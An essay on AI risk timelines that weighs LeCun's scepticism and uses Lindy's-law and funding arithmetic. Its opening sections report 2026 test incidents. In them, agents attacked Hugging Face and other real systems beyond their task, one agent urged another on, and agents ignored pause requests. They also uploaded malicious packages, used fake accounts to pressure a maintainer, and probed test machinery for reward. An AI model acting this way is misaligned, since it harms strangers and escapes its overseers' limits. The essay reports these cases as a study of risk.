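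These agents were a long way from general intelligence. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and took on goals from other agents without much suspicion. When one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. A more sensible system would have stopped as soon as it had the answer. Poor judgement made this system more dangerous, contrary to premise (2), which assumes that large gaps in a system's abilities make it safer.

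AISI had its own incident in the same month. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it and found no real-world harm.

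Some of Anthropic's models also reached the open internet during tests and attacked real systems, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

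### LeCun's account of the incidents

LeCun has "zero concerns" about such episodes. He told Fortune in October that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Their developers had meant to keep them in sandboxes, sealed-off computers for testing AI, but he said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

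LeCun has a good case. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were working on hacking problems with some of their safeguards off, so it isn't very surprising that they hacked. OpenAI's own chronology includes warnings that didn't reach the right people. LeCun's account fits Anthropic's incidents even better. They all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A person in that position might have done the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that when the company searched its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its own sandbox, only cases of models making use of badly configured sandboxes.

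But leaky sandboxes can't explain AISI's incident, because the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. The agents were allowed to use it for the task, but in 10 of 122 runs they used it against strangers. AISI (2026) therefore went on to investigate failures of alignment, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend or stay within the limits they set, as well as failures of containment.

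It is also a stretch to say the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what they were asked. OpenAI had asked them to solve problems. Some of them acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the task and the attack "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the test's machinery had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded these attempts. The agents could be described as doing what training rewarded, which may be what LeCun has in mind. But people who worry about losing control of AI are worried about this gap between what developers reward and what they want.

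LeCun could accept all this and still say that better engineering would fix it. He may be right, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra keeps within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But calling the failures "preventable" means that competent people could have stopped them, which doesn't support premise (2), that the machines themselves aren't capable of the harm. If carelessness was enough to let a flawed system loose on another company, then control can fail without general intelligence. These failures were brief and did little damage. A similar failure inside a hospital network or an electricity grid could do much more, and it is hard to see which of the missing abilities an AI would need before it could cause one.

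### Takeover

LeCun makes a stronger case about takeover. In Seoul on 12 October, he called it science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have accumulated, and that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers. He added that AI improves gradually, in one field after another, so a superhuman system won't suddenly appear and rule everyone. He thinks that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

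The comparison with jets counts against premise (2), since a jet has no general intelligence and can kill hundreds of people if its makers neglect those standards. Gradual progress is somewhat reassuring because it gives defenders time to adapt, but it can still be fast. Within a few versions, one company's models went from failing every attempt at AISI's hardest test to passing every attempt.

His point about ability is harder to answer. Nothing that happened in 2026 looked like a system holding power against people who were determined to take it back. To do that for years, a system would probably have to learn things that nobody had written down, which Byrnes thinks language models can't do. It would have to stick to an aim through endless complications, which the agents on OpenAI's message board couldn't do when the aim was to pass a test. It would also need power stations and factories,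 so LeCun's doubts about the physical world apply directly. A sceptic who expects all three abilities to take decades has a real argument that takeover will take decades too.

The claim that takeover requires general intelligence has two weaknesses. First, people might do the physical work for an AI, for pay or without knowing whom they were working for, and thousands of copies of a model sharing notes might make up for some of what a single copy can't learn. Second, the claim is true by definition if takeover means takeover by a system better than people at nearly everything. It is informative only if takeover means lasting power over people, however the system gets it, and then it is an open question whether a system with uneven abilities could take over.

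### Two meanings of "dangerous"

The argument for long timelines often relies on this ambiguity. The sceptic argues that takeover needs abilities that language models lack, which may well be true, and concludes that dangerous AI is far off. The listener takes this conclusion to cover every kind of catastrophe. Let T be the chance of an AI takeover by some date and H the chance of any AI catastrophe by then. A takeover is one kind of catastrophe, so H is at least as large as T and can be much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 2 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe from misuse or a lesser loss of control is 15 per cent. H is then between 15 and 17 per cent, depending on how much the two overlap. Proving that takeover was impossible would reduce T to zero but leave H at 15 per cent.

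So premise (2) may be true of takeover, but the events of 2026 already contradict it for serious harm. Nobody has shown which missing ability prevents AI from causing catastrophic harm.

Experiments could make the claim about takeover less speculative. AISI's network had no defenders, so the obvious next step is to add some who can change the network during an attack. OpenAI's rebuilding of its software was a crude version of this, and the agents were back within days, though the defenders didn't know what they were facing. If agents kept losing whenever defenders did something unfamiliar, and newer models with more compute lost just as often, that would be good evidence that the agents lack something scaling doesn't supply. Developers could test LeCun's version by having agents run a small factory for months without human help and checking whether they fail because they mispredict the physical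 results of their decisions.

A more direct test would be to give an agent a long task against human opponents and let a person help only with what language models are supposed to be bad at, such as forming a new concept when the old ones stop working. If the agent then went from losing to winning, the missing ability would be a real bottleneck. That would strengthen the case that an AI takeover is far off, but weaken the case that misuse is, because anyone who wanted to do harm could provide the same help.

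## How long the discovery of a successor might take

If an AI takeover needs abilities that language models lack, its date depends partly on when someone finds a method that provides them. Premise (3) is that this discovery is decades away. The people searching don't know how close they are, so any estimate must be based on how long earlier discoveries took or on an opinion about what is missing. Alexander's estimate of a one-in-four chance within three to five years is based on earlier discoveries and can be reproduced with a little algebra.

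### Alexander's estimate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer and the language model without another advance of that size, so he expects to wait nine more. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so he expects to wait another sixteen for an advance as big as that.

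To turn this into probabilities, assume that the present is a random moment in the gap between one big advance and the next. Let t0 be the number of years since the last advance. The remaining wait is longer than t years if the t0 years already gone make up less than t0/(t0 + t) of the whole gap. A random moment falls in the first tenth of a gap one time in ten and in the first half one time in two, so

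chance of waiting longer than t = t0/(t0 + t)

The median wait is t0, and there is a one-in-four chance that the wait ends within a third of that time. By Alexander's figures, an advance like the language model (t0 = 9) has a one-in-four chance of arriving within three years and an even chance within nine. For one like deep learning (t0 = 16), those periods are a little over five years and sixteen years.

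The same formula gives a 31 per cent chance of waiting more than 20 years for an advance like the language model, and a 44 per cent chance for one like deep learning. Alexander mentions the distribution's heavy tail, but only to explain why the 25 per cent point isn't half the median. Anyone who accepts the whole calculation should think a wait of decades quite possible, but premise (3) makes the much stronger claim that the search *will* take decades.

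### How far to trust the formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this formula in 1993 and applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species, among other things. Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know a thing's age. Once you know that a gap has already lasted nine years, you need to know what share of the gaps that reach nine years also reach 29, and assuming that you are observing the gap at a random moment doesn't give you that share. The formula is right only if the number of gaps that last beyond a given length halves each time that length doubles, so that, for example, half as many last over 40 years as over 20.

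In Caves's baseball example, the Chicago White Sox had last won the World Series in 1917, and in 1996 Gott's rule would have given them a 10 per cent chance of winning another by 2005. If every club had an equal chance each year, theirs would have been 26 per cent. They did win in 2005, but the second estimate would have been better even if they had not, because it uses some knowledge of how baseball works. Caves would use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Big advances in AI may qualify, since nobody knows a typical interval between them, but the formula would then mostly express that lack of knowledge.

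Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula by another route. Suppose that discoveries arrive at a constant rate of λ a year. If you knew λ, the chance of no discovery in t years would be e^(−λt). You don't know it, but t0 years without a discovery make high rates less plausible, and on their assumptions each possible λ gets a weight of t0·e^(−t0·λ). Averaging over every λ from zero to infinity gives

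∫ t0·e^(−t0·λ) · e^(−t·λ) dλ = t0/(t0 + t)

The distribution has a heavy tail because the discovery rate, λ, might be tiny. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and people haven't been waiting long. A sceptic who thinks the brain relies on many undiscovered principles believes there is such a reason, and a calculation that starts in 2017 can't refute that belief.

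They also give a version for several past discoveries, which can use more of Alexander's list than its last big entry. If a record T years long begins with a discovery and contains S discoveries in all, the chance of no more in the next t years is (T/(T + t))^S. Since 1967, Alexander's list has three advances at least as important as the language model: networks with several layers, deep learning, and the language model itself. This gives a 42 per cent chance that no other arrives within 20 years, and a 14 per cent chance that one arrives within three. Starting the record in 2010 changes those figures to 20 and 29 per cent. The difference comes almost entirely from the 43 years between 1967 and 2010. One reason to leave those years out is that computers were so slow, but a sceptic can reply that the field may be short of something just as important now.

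"About as long again" could refer to either the median or the average remaining wait. Alexander uses the median, but *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law in terms of the average remaining life. If the average remaining wait equals t0, the chance of waiting longer than t is the square of the chance in Alexander's version. The chance of waiting more than 20 years for an advance like the language model then falls from 31 per cent to 10 per cent.

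### The starting date

The choice of starting date matters even more. An obvious alternative to Alexander's dates is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field. Researchers have wanted to build general intelligence ever since and haven't succeeded, so t0 would be 70 years.

| Counting from | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within | Chance of waiting over 20 years | Chance of waiting over 50 years |
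|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 31% | 15% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 44% | 24% |
| The Dartmouth workshop (1956) | 23 years | 70 years | 78% | 58% |

Someone who counts from Dartmouth already has most of premise (3).

Alexander's dates measure the wait for the next big advance, while the Dartmouth date measures the wait for general intelligence. His argument works only if these are the same event, and they might not be. The next advance as big as the language model could be something else, such as much cheaper training. If only one big advance in three turns out to be the one that general intelligence requires, every waiting time triples. Counting from 2017, the required advance would then have an even chance of arriving within 27 years and a one-in-four chance of arriving within nine.

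Counting from Dartmouth has the opposite fault, because it assumes that 70 years of work have brought general intelligence no closer. If several discoveries were necessary in 1956, researchers have presumably made some of them since. The same count would also have done poorly at predicting a program that can hold a fluent conversation, another old ambition of the field. At the end of 2016, it would have given a 9 per cent chance of such a program by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Events with a 9 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so this is only mild evidence against counting from 1956.

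### More than one missing discovery

The calculations so far are for a single missing discovery. Suppose instead that several are missing, that researchers must find each one before they can start looking for the next, and that each search takes ten years on average, with the same chance of success every year. The chance of finding them all is then as follows.

| Missing discoveries | Chance of finishing within 10 years | Chance of finishing within 20 years |
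|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 86% |
| Two | 26% | 59% |
| Three | 8% | 32% |
| Five | under 1% | 5% |

This is the sceptic's best argument for a long timeline. No single search in the table is especially slow, but the chance of finishing five of them within 20 years is only 5 per cent.

The figures assume that the searches happen one after another. If separate teams could look for three missing discoveries at the same time, the chance of having all three would be 25 per cent within ten years and 65 per cent within twenty. Some overlap seems likely, since LeCun's company can work on world models while somebody else works on continual learning. But researchers may need to make one discovery before they can see what the next problem is.

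The ten-year average is invented, but Alexander's assumptions lead to a similar result. If discoveries arrive at an unknown constant rate, the chance of making k of them within t years is (t/(t0 + t))^k, where t0 is the number of years since 2017. His 25 per cent chance within three years falls to 6 per cent if two discoveries are missing, and to less than 2 per cent if three are. Over 20 years, the chances are 69 per cent for one discovery, 48 per cent for two and 33 per cent for three. Needing a second discovery therefore makes an early arrival much less likely, but leaves a large chance of arrival within 20 years.

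Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a single big thing to find, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that people have and language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about a hundred million repeating units, which he thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The brain's design must fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with that same design.

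One commenter replied that the brain looks far more complex than a language model. The commenter added that a language model also has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet today's models still took many years of research. This seems right, because a method that is short to write down can still take a very long time to find. Even if Byrnes is right about the simple core, he has shown only that few discoveries may remain.

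Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, that dozens of theories about it contradict one another, and that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't produced the algorithm. He tends to say that the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, while admitting that nobody knows. He won't rule out an early date, because going from no language models to GPT-4 took five years, but his impression of current research makes him doubt that anyone will get there in under five. His estimate is an opinion, not a calculation, but he is as sure as anyone that language models will fall short, and most of his range is still sooner than "decades".

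### Whether ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the next big one may take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about the same. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, so he expects progress to be quicker than Lindy's law implies and calls the law a "useful upper bound".

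The best-known study of the question is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues. They compared the results of research with the number of people doing it. For decades, chip makers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in productivity in crop research and medicine.

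Their findings fit Alexander's account, in which ideas get harder to find and growing numbers of researchers make up for it. They also show that discoveries would slow if that growth stopped. Suppose that one discovery is missing and that the current rate is one every ten years. If the rate stays constant, the chance of success is 63 per cent within ten years and 86 per cent within twenty, as before. If the number of researchers levels off and the rate falls by 7 per cent a year, the chance is 51 per cent within ten years and 65 per cent within twenty. If the number of researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and the rate rises by 7 per cent a year, the chance is 76 per cent within ten years and 99 per cent within twenty. Over ten years, even fairly strong trends in either direction matter less than whether one discovery is missing or two.

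It isn't clear how well the comparison with chips applies. Chip makers improved a known design in thousands of small steps, whereas deep learning and the transformer changed the design. There have been too few changes of that kind to measure a trend. The number of AI researchers is also a poor measure of how many are looking for a successor, because so many work on improving language models.

The estimate that counts from Dartmouth also changes if it accounts for growth in the number of researchers. Very few people worked on AI for much of those 70 years. Suppose, as an illustration, that the amount of research has grown by 10 per cent a year since 1956. The total would then equal about ten years of work at today's level. If Lindy's law applies to work done instead of years passed, the chance of waiting more than 20 years falls from 78 per cent to about a third if research stays at today's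 level, and to about 15 per cent if it keeps growing at the same rate.

But this assumes that an hour of research achieves as much today as it did in 1956. If difficulty has risen as fast as the amount of research, the two cancel out and the chance goes back to 78 per cent. Alexander says they usually roughly cancel out, so he can't dismiss the Dartmouth count just because there were few early AI researchers. He has to rely on his other claim, that the recent growth in AI research is exceptional.

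### Why nobody has found it already

One objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he lists a few inventions that arguably did, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions.

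Byrnes considers the human cortex the strongest evidence that important ideas about learning are still undiscovered, but in 2025 he also used the Riemann hypothesis as a comparison. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026), and whoever found one could expect lasting fame. Nobody had found one by then, and Byrnes guessed that this was because the problem was hard. He thought even billions of dollars from companies might not have been enough. He added that a proof that is hard to find needn't be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

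The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis was a good reply to anyone who thought that no better method existed, but it was less helpful for estimating when one would be found. The hypothesis was 166 years old in 2025 and still unproved, so a sceptic could have accepted the comparison and concluded that a successor to language models might be a century away.

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof supports Byrnes's basic point, because generations of mathematicians had missed it. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador says it may not have required a new kind of mathematics. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, used Claude to map five computer-checked proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. The mathematician Terence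 Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, and the proof may supply such a connection. A successor to language models could similarly combine methods that researchers have already published.

Other parts of Byrnes's reply look weaker now. The proof came from an AI company's model when AI companies were putting serious effort into mathematics, so the objector was closer to right than Byrnes about what a well-funded search can do. If such searches can solve problems this hard, the well-funded AI industry's failure so far to find a successor is stronger evidence that one is hard to find, at least if the industry has really been looking. The proof also isn't elegant yet, at 17 million lines of code, though Zvi quotes Alpöge as expecting mathematicians to simplify it massively.

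The proof is also evidence against estimating the remaining wait from the time already spent. For a problem 167 years old, Lindy's law gives a 5 per cent chance of a solution within nine years and about 0.07 per cent within 40 days. Zvi reports that Claude, asked about a 40-day window, estimated 0.05 per cent. Forecasts on the site Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before it appeared. Zador says that five weeks before the proof, Tao guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

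There had been a warning on 19 October, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but the forecast dates were still years too late. Lindy's law assumes that the rate of discovery is constant, and here the rate jumped when AI joined the search. Estimates that count from Dartmouth could fail in the same way if language models are good at searching for their own replacement.

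The same may not happen with every old problem. P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, was still unsolved when Zvi wrote. He quotes a report that the chance of someone resolving it before 2028 had risen on prediction markets from 5 per cent to over 50 within a week, and he thinks that was an overreaction.

A proposed successor is also harder to check than a proposed proof, which favours longer timelines. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, and a computer can check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, and that by the next day dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had confirmed it. Nobody has stated exactly what a successor must do, and researchers have to build and train a new learning method to find out whether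 it works. Even a good method may look useless on a small scale. Networks with several layers existed in 1967, and Byrnes recalls that deep learning was still a backwater in 2012. The successor to the language model may therefore already have been published, with hardly anyone paying attention to it.

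## Whether today's investment pays for the search or crowds it out

Even if somebody has already published the successor to language models, it won't matter until somebody pays to develop it. Most of the money in AI goes to language models and the data centres that run them, and companies pursuing something else get much less. If language models stalled, some of that money could move to a successor or it could disappear, and the date when dangerous AI arrives depends heavily on which happens.

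### What the alternatives have received

LeCun's start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is building the world models he thinks AI needs. It was less than three months old when it announced its first big funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The company raised $1.1 billion in seed funding, according to its law firm (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." Of these start-ups, its approach is closest to what Byrnes thinks is missing.

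World Labs, co-founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, builds models of three-dimensional space. The company names robotics and scientific discovery among its aims (World Labs, 2026), though its first product makes virtual 3D worlds from text, images or video. It had raised money before 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk*, 2026).

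Safe Superintelligence (SSI), co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has no public research plan. Rosenberg and Kotite, *The Rise of the NeoLab*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* cover its early funding. In July, NVIDIA (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, announced a partnership that will increase SSI's compute tenfold. Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported the size of the accompanying investment.

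Two smaller companies have more specific ideas. Adaption Labs wants to build AI systems that need less computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). Rosenberg and Kotite list it among the companies working on continual learning. Ndea, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, combines deep learning with program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that solves a problem. Ndea appears not to have announced how much it has raised.

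| Start-up | Money announced or reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AMI | $1.03 billion (March 2026) | Bloomberg |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion (April 2026) | Cooley |
| World Labs | About $230 million (before 2026) | SiliconANGLE |
| World Labs | $1 billion (February 2026) | World Labs |
| SSI | $1 billion (2024) | Rosenberg and Kotite |
| SSI | $2 billion (2025) | The Decoder |
| SSI | $5 billion from NVIDIA (July 2026) | Seetharaman |
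| Adaption Labs | $50 million (February 2026) | Kahn |

Some of this money may not have been paid yet. Companies say they have "raised" a sum when investors have agreed to provide it, and investors sometimes pay in instalments. Autodesk (2026), the design software company, says it has made its $200 million investment in World Labs, which is a firmer statement than most. The NVIDIA deal is less clear. The joint announcement says that NVIDIA has invested in SSI but gives no amount, while Seetharaman's source said that NVIDIA *will* invest $5 billion. Without that deal, the table adds up to about $6.4 billion.

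Wider counts give larger totals. Rosenberg and Kotite count more than 40 "neolabs", start-ups that put research ahead of products, which had raised $40 billion between them by June 2026. Those pursuing general intelligence had raised $15 billion of that. Sina's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reports that the investment firm Leonis Capital counted $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024, but this includes robotics and AI for science. Some companies are hard to classify because they could pursue their goals with language models. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has just raised $1.2 billion for one such company, Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

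Even $15 billion probably overstates what the alternatives have received, because it includes companies that broke away from the leading laboratories and may still be building language models. The term "world model" is also used loosely. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports Li's complaint that people apply it to anything from a video model that makes beautiful but impossible flames to a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately. Money invested in world models to make better video games may therefore fund very little of LeCun's search.

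Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made $496.7 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*. If they kept up the third quarter's pace, the year's total would be about $699 billion. The $15 billion that neolabs raised over several years is about 2 per cent of that, and AMI's whole round equals about 13 hours of spending at that rate. The comparison is a bit unfair, because some of the four companies' data centres have nothing to do with AI and a research start-up doesn't need to own any. But $15 billion is also only about 4 per cent of the nearly $400 billion that the leading AI companies have raised, by Rosenberg and Kotite's count.

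It is still a lot of money for research. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT, and that was enough to develop language models to the point where the public noticed them. The neolabs pursuing general intelligence have nearly three times as much. A dollar buys less now, since researchers cost more and investors expect larger demonstrations, but the alternatives do now have funding. To defend premise (3), a sceptic has to argue that the money is going to the wrong ideas, or that the language-model boom harms the search more than this money helps it.

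### How language models could slow the search

François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, argues that investment in language models has crowded out other work. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He said this was because OpenAI had stopped publishing its most advanced research, which led other companies to do the same, and because language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else. The figure is a guess, since nobody can observe how the field would have developed without ChatGPT.

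The point about publication seems right to me in principle, because language models depended on published research. Google researchers invented the transformer and published it, and OpenAI then committed itself to scaling it up. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI would have had to discover it independently. A successor that needs two discoveries could now be delayed because two companies each have one and don't know about the other's. The alternatives don't solve this problem, since SSI is secretive too.

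Language-model companies also compete with the start-ups for people. Rosenberg and Kotite say that established companies can offer the staff of a failing neolab ten times their pay. But people have moved the other way too. More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind alone, and LeCun left Meta after 12 years (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). O'Brien reports that Louis Castricato gave up a doctorate at Brown University after nearly eight years of studying language models because the fundamental research seemed finished and only applications were left. Castricato now builds game worlds, so not every departure adds to the search for general intelligence, but some people who doubt the boom have clearly been able to leave.

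Compute may be the worst bottleneck. It typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, and Rosenberg and Kotite think the real constraint is now guaranteed access to chips for several years, not money. Language-model companies want the same chips and can sign much bigger contracts, so a start-up with a billion dollars might be unable to test its idea at the scale where the idea would start to work.

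On the other hand, the same boom also funds some of the alternatives. NVIDIA, which makes much of its money selling chips for language models, has invested in AMI, World Labs and SSI. Rosenberg and Kotite found that it invests in AI model companies more often than any venture capital firm. Investors have also seen OpenAI and Anthropic grow from research groups into huge businesses, which makes them more willing to fund new ones. Without language models, LeCun might have had fewer competitors for talent, but I doubt that anyone would have given his three-month-old company a billion dollars to develop AI that models the physical world.

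There is less evidence about exploratory research inside the large companies, which don't publish how they divide their research budgets. Meta let LeCun develop JEPA for years and released V-JEPA 2, so at least one large company paid for a serious alternative, though he then left to pursue it elsewhere. Ndea says, in a company description that the job site Zero G Talent reposted, that every leading laboratory has begun to explore program synthesis but that most consider it a small part of what AGI needs. Ndea has an interest in making both claims. One of Alexander's readers on Astral Codex Ten thought that companies were working on every available approach, but with far less than their full strength. This is only an opinion, but it fits the little public evidence there is.

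Suppose Chollet is right that the boom slows the search, and suppose it halves the rate of discovery. If one discovery is missing and would take ten years on average at the normal rate, the chance of finding it within 20 years falls from 86 to 63 per cent. That is a real delay, but it falls far short of establishing premise (3). The slowdown would also last only as long as language models kept attracting the people and chips. If language models stalled, the search would speed up, provided there was still money to pay for it.

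### Whether companies would switch within months

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling up language models still improves results. He predicts that once it stops doing so, there will be "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, and then scaling will continue from where it left off.

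He offers no evidence for the few months, but there are partial precedents. In December 2024, many people thought that making models bigger had stopped working, because no company had produced a convincing leap since GPT-4. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Willison, 2024) describes how talk in the industry had by then shifted to "inference scaling", which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI had already shown its first reasoning model, o1, in September, and DeepSeek released r1 the following January. So the industry found another way to use compute, and a competitor caught up within about four months.

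The switch was quick partly because OpenAI had already been working on reasoning while bigger models still looked like the obvious plan. That gives some support to Alexander's forecast, but it is in tension with his claim that laboratories won't risk new approaches until they have to. Reasoning was also a small change that kept the transformer, the text prediction and most of the training, so the switch is weak evidence of how long replacing any of them would take.

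Deep learning is a better precedent for a large change. AlexNet, a deep network, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By the end of 2013, Google had bought its creators' company, and Facebook had hired LeCun to start a laboratory. Large companies can move fast once someone has shown that a method works. But AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a type that LeCun had built in the late 1980s. It was one of the ideas "lying around" for more than twenty years, and for most of that time few people could have known it was the one to pursue.

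Money can move even faster. According to Seetharaman, NVIDIA and SSI reached their deal within weeks. Even a small shift in spending by the largest companies would transform the search, since 5 per cent of their 2026 capital spending is about $35 billion, more than twice what the neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised. If recent history is a guide, a working method would soon spread beyond the company that found it. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* points out that developers of open models have reproduced every advance in architecture of the past three years.

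So the money could move and a proven method could spread within months. But nobody has shown that the laboratories could find out that quickly which shelved idea works. If they try ten, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being the answer, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one works and Alexander is right. Otherwise the companies face a long and uncertain wait for a discovery. The chance that all ten fail is higher if the ideas share a flaw, such as relying on deep learning when something else is necessary.

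At Brown University in April, LeCun said that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it. He added that AI had always turned out to be harder than researchers thought. His forecast is more cautious than Alexander's, even though he has a billion dollars and a head start on developing a shelved idea. It should count against "a few months" for any successor that departs as far from language models as his does.

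A further problem, which Alexander doesn't address, is that his mechanism starts when language models stall, while Byrnes expects them to lack an ability rather than stall. If Byrnes is right, companies could keep making money from better models and might never feel the confusion that is supposed to send them back to ideas they had shelved. Steady progress that never reaches general intelligence could therefore be worse for the search than a stall.

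### If the money runs out

A sceptic can also argue that a stall would have the opposite effect to the one Alexander expects. Investors have paid for data centres because they expect enormous future revenue. If language models disappoint them, they may withdraw rather than pay for a second attempt with a different method, and that would end most of the search. I think this is the best argument for long timelines based on investment.

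LeCun gave a version of this warning in June 2026, when he told CNBC that AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). A company that charges less than its service costs loses more money as it grows, and can continue only as long as investors cover the losses. LeCun benefits if people lose faith in his competitors, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting him. The bubble could burst even if the models keep improving, if revenue falls short of what investors have already paid for.

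The figures for 2026 are ambiguous. Private AI funding fell from $242 billion in the first quarter to about $144 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third, according to AIAIAI.FYI. But a few giant deals can distort a quarter's total, and funding in the third quarter still ran at nearly double the 2025 pace. Capital spending by the four large companies rose over the same period.

A bust would also hurt the alternatives. They have little or no revenue, and some of their investors, especially NVIDIA, depend on the language-model business. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research without revenue, but the Leonis Capital report points out that a recognised series of clinical trials gives their investors regular evidence of progress. Neolabs have nothing comparable, so nervous investors might be unable to tell a promising one from a hopeless one. Rosenberg and Kotite describe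 how a single company could fail when its money runs out, with its staff returning to the large laboratories and no one left to develop its inventions. In a general bust, the large laboratories might not be hiring.

AI has lost funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not lived up to its promises, and the government cut most of its support. American military funding shrank around the same time. In the late 1980s the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, and for the special computers that ran them. Researchers call these periods "AI winters". During the second, many avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in grant applications.

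This example illustrates how much a winter could matter. As before, researchers must make the missing discoveries one after another, and each takes ten years on average at the normal rate. The winter begins two years from now and cuts the rate of discovery by 80 per cent, either for ten years or permanently.

| | One discovery, within 10 years | One discovery, within 20 years | Two discoveries, within 20 years |
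|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 63% | 86% | 59% |
| Ten-year winter | 30% | 70% | 34% |
| Permanent cut | 30% | 43% | 11% |

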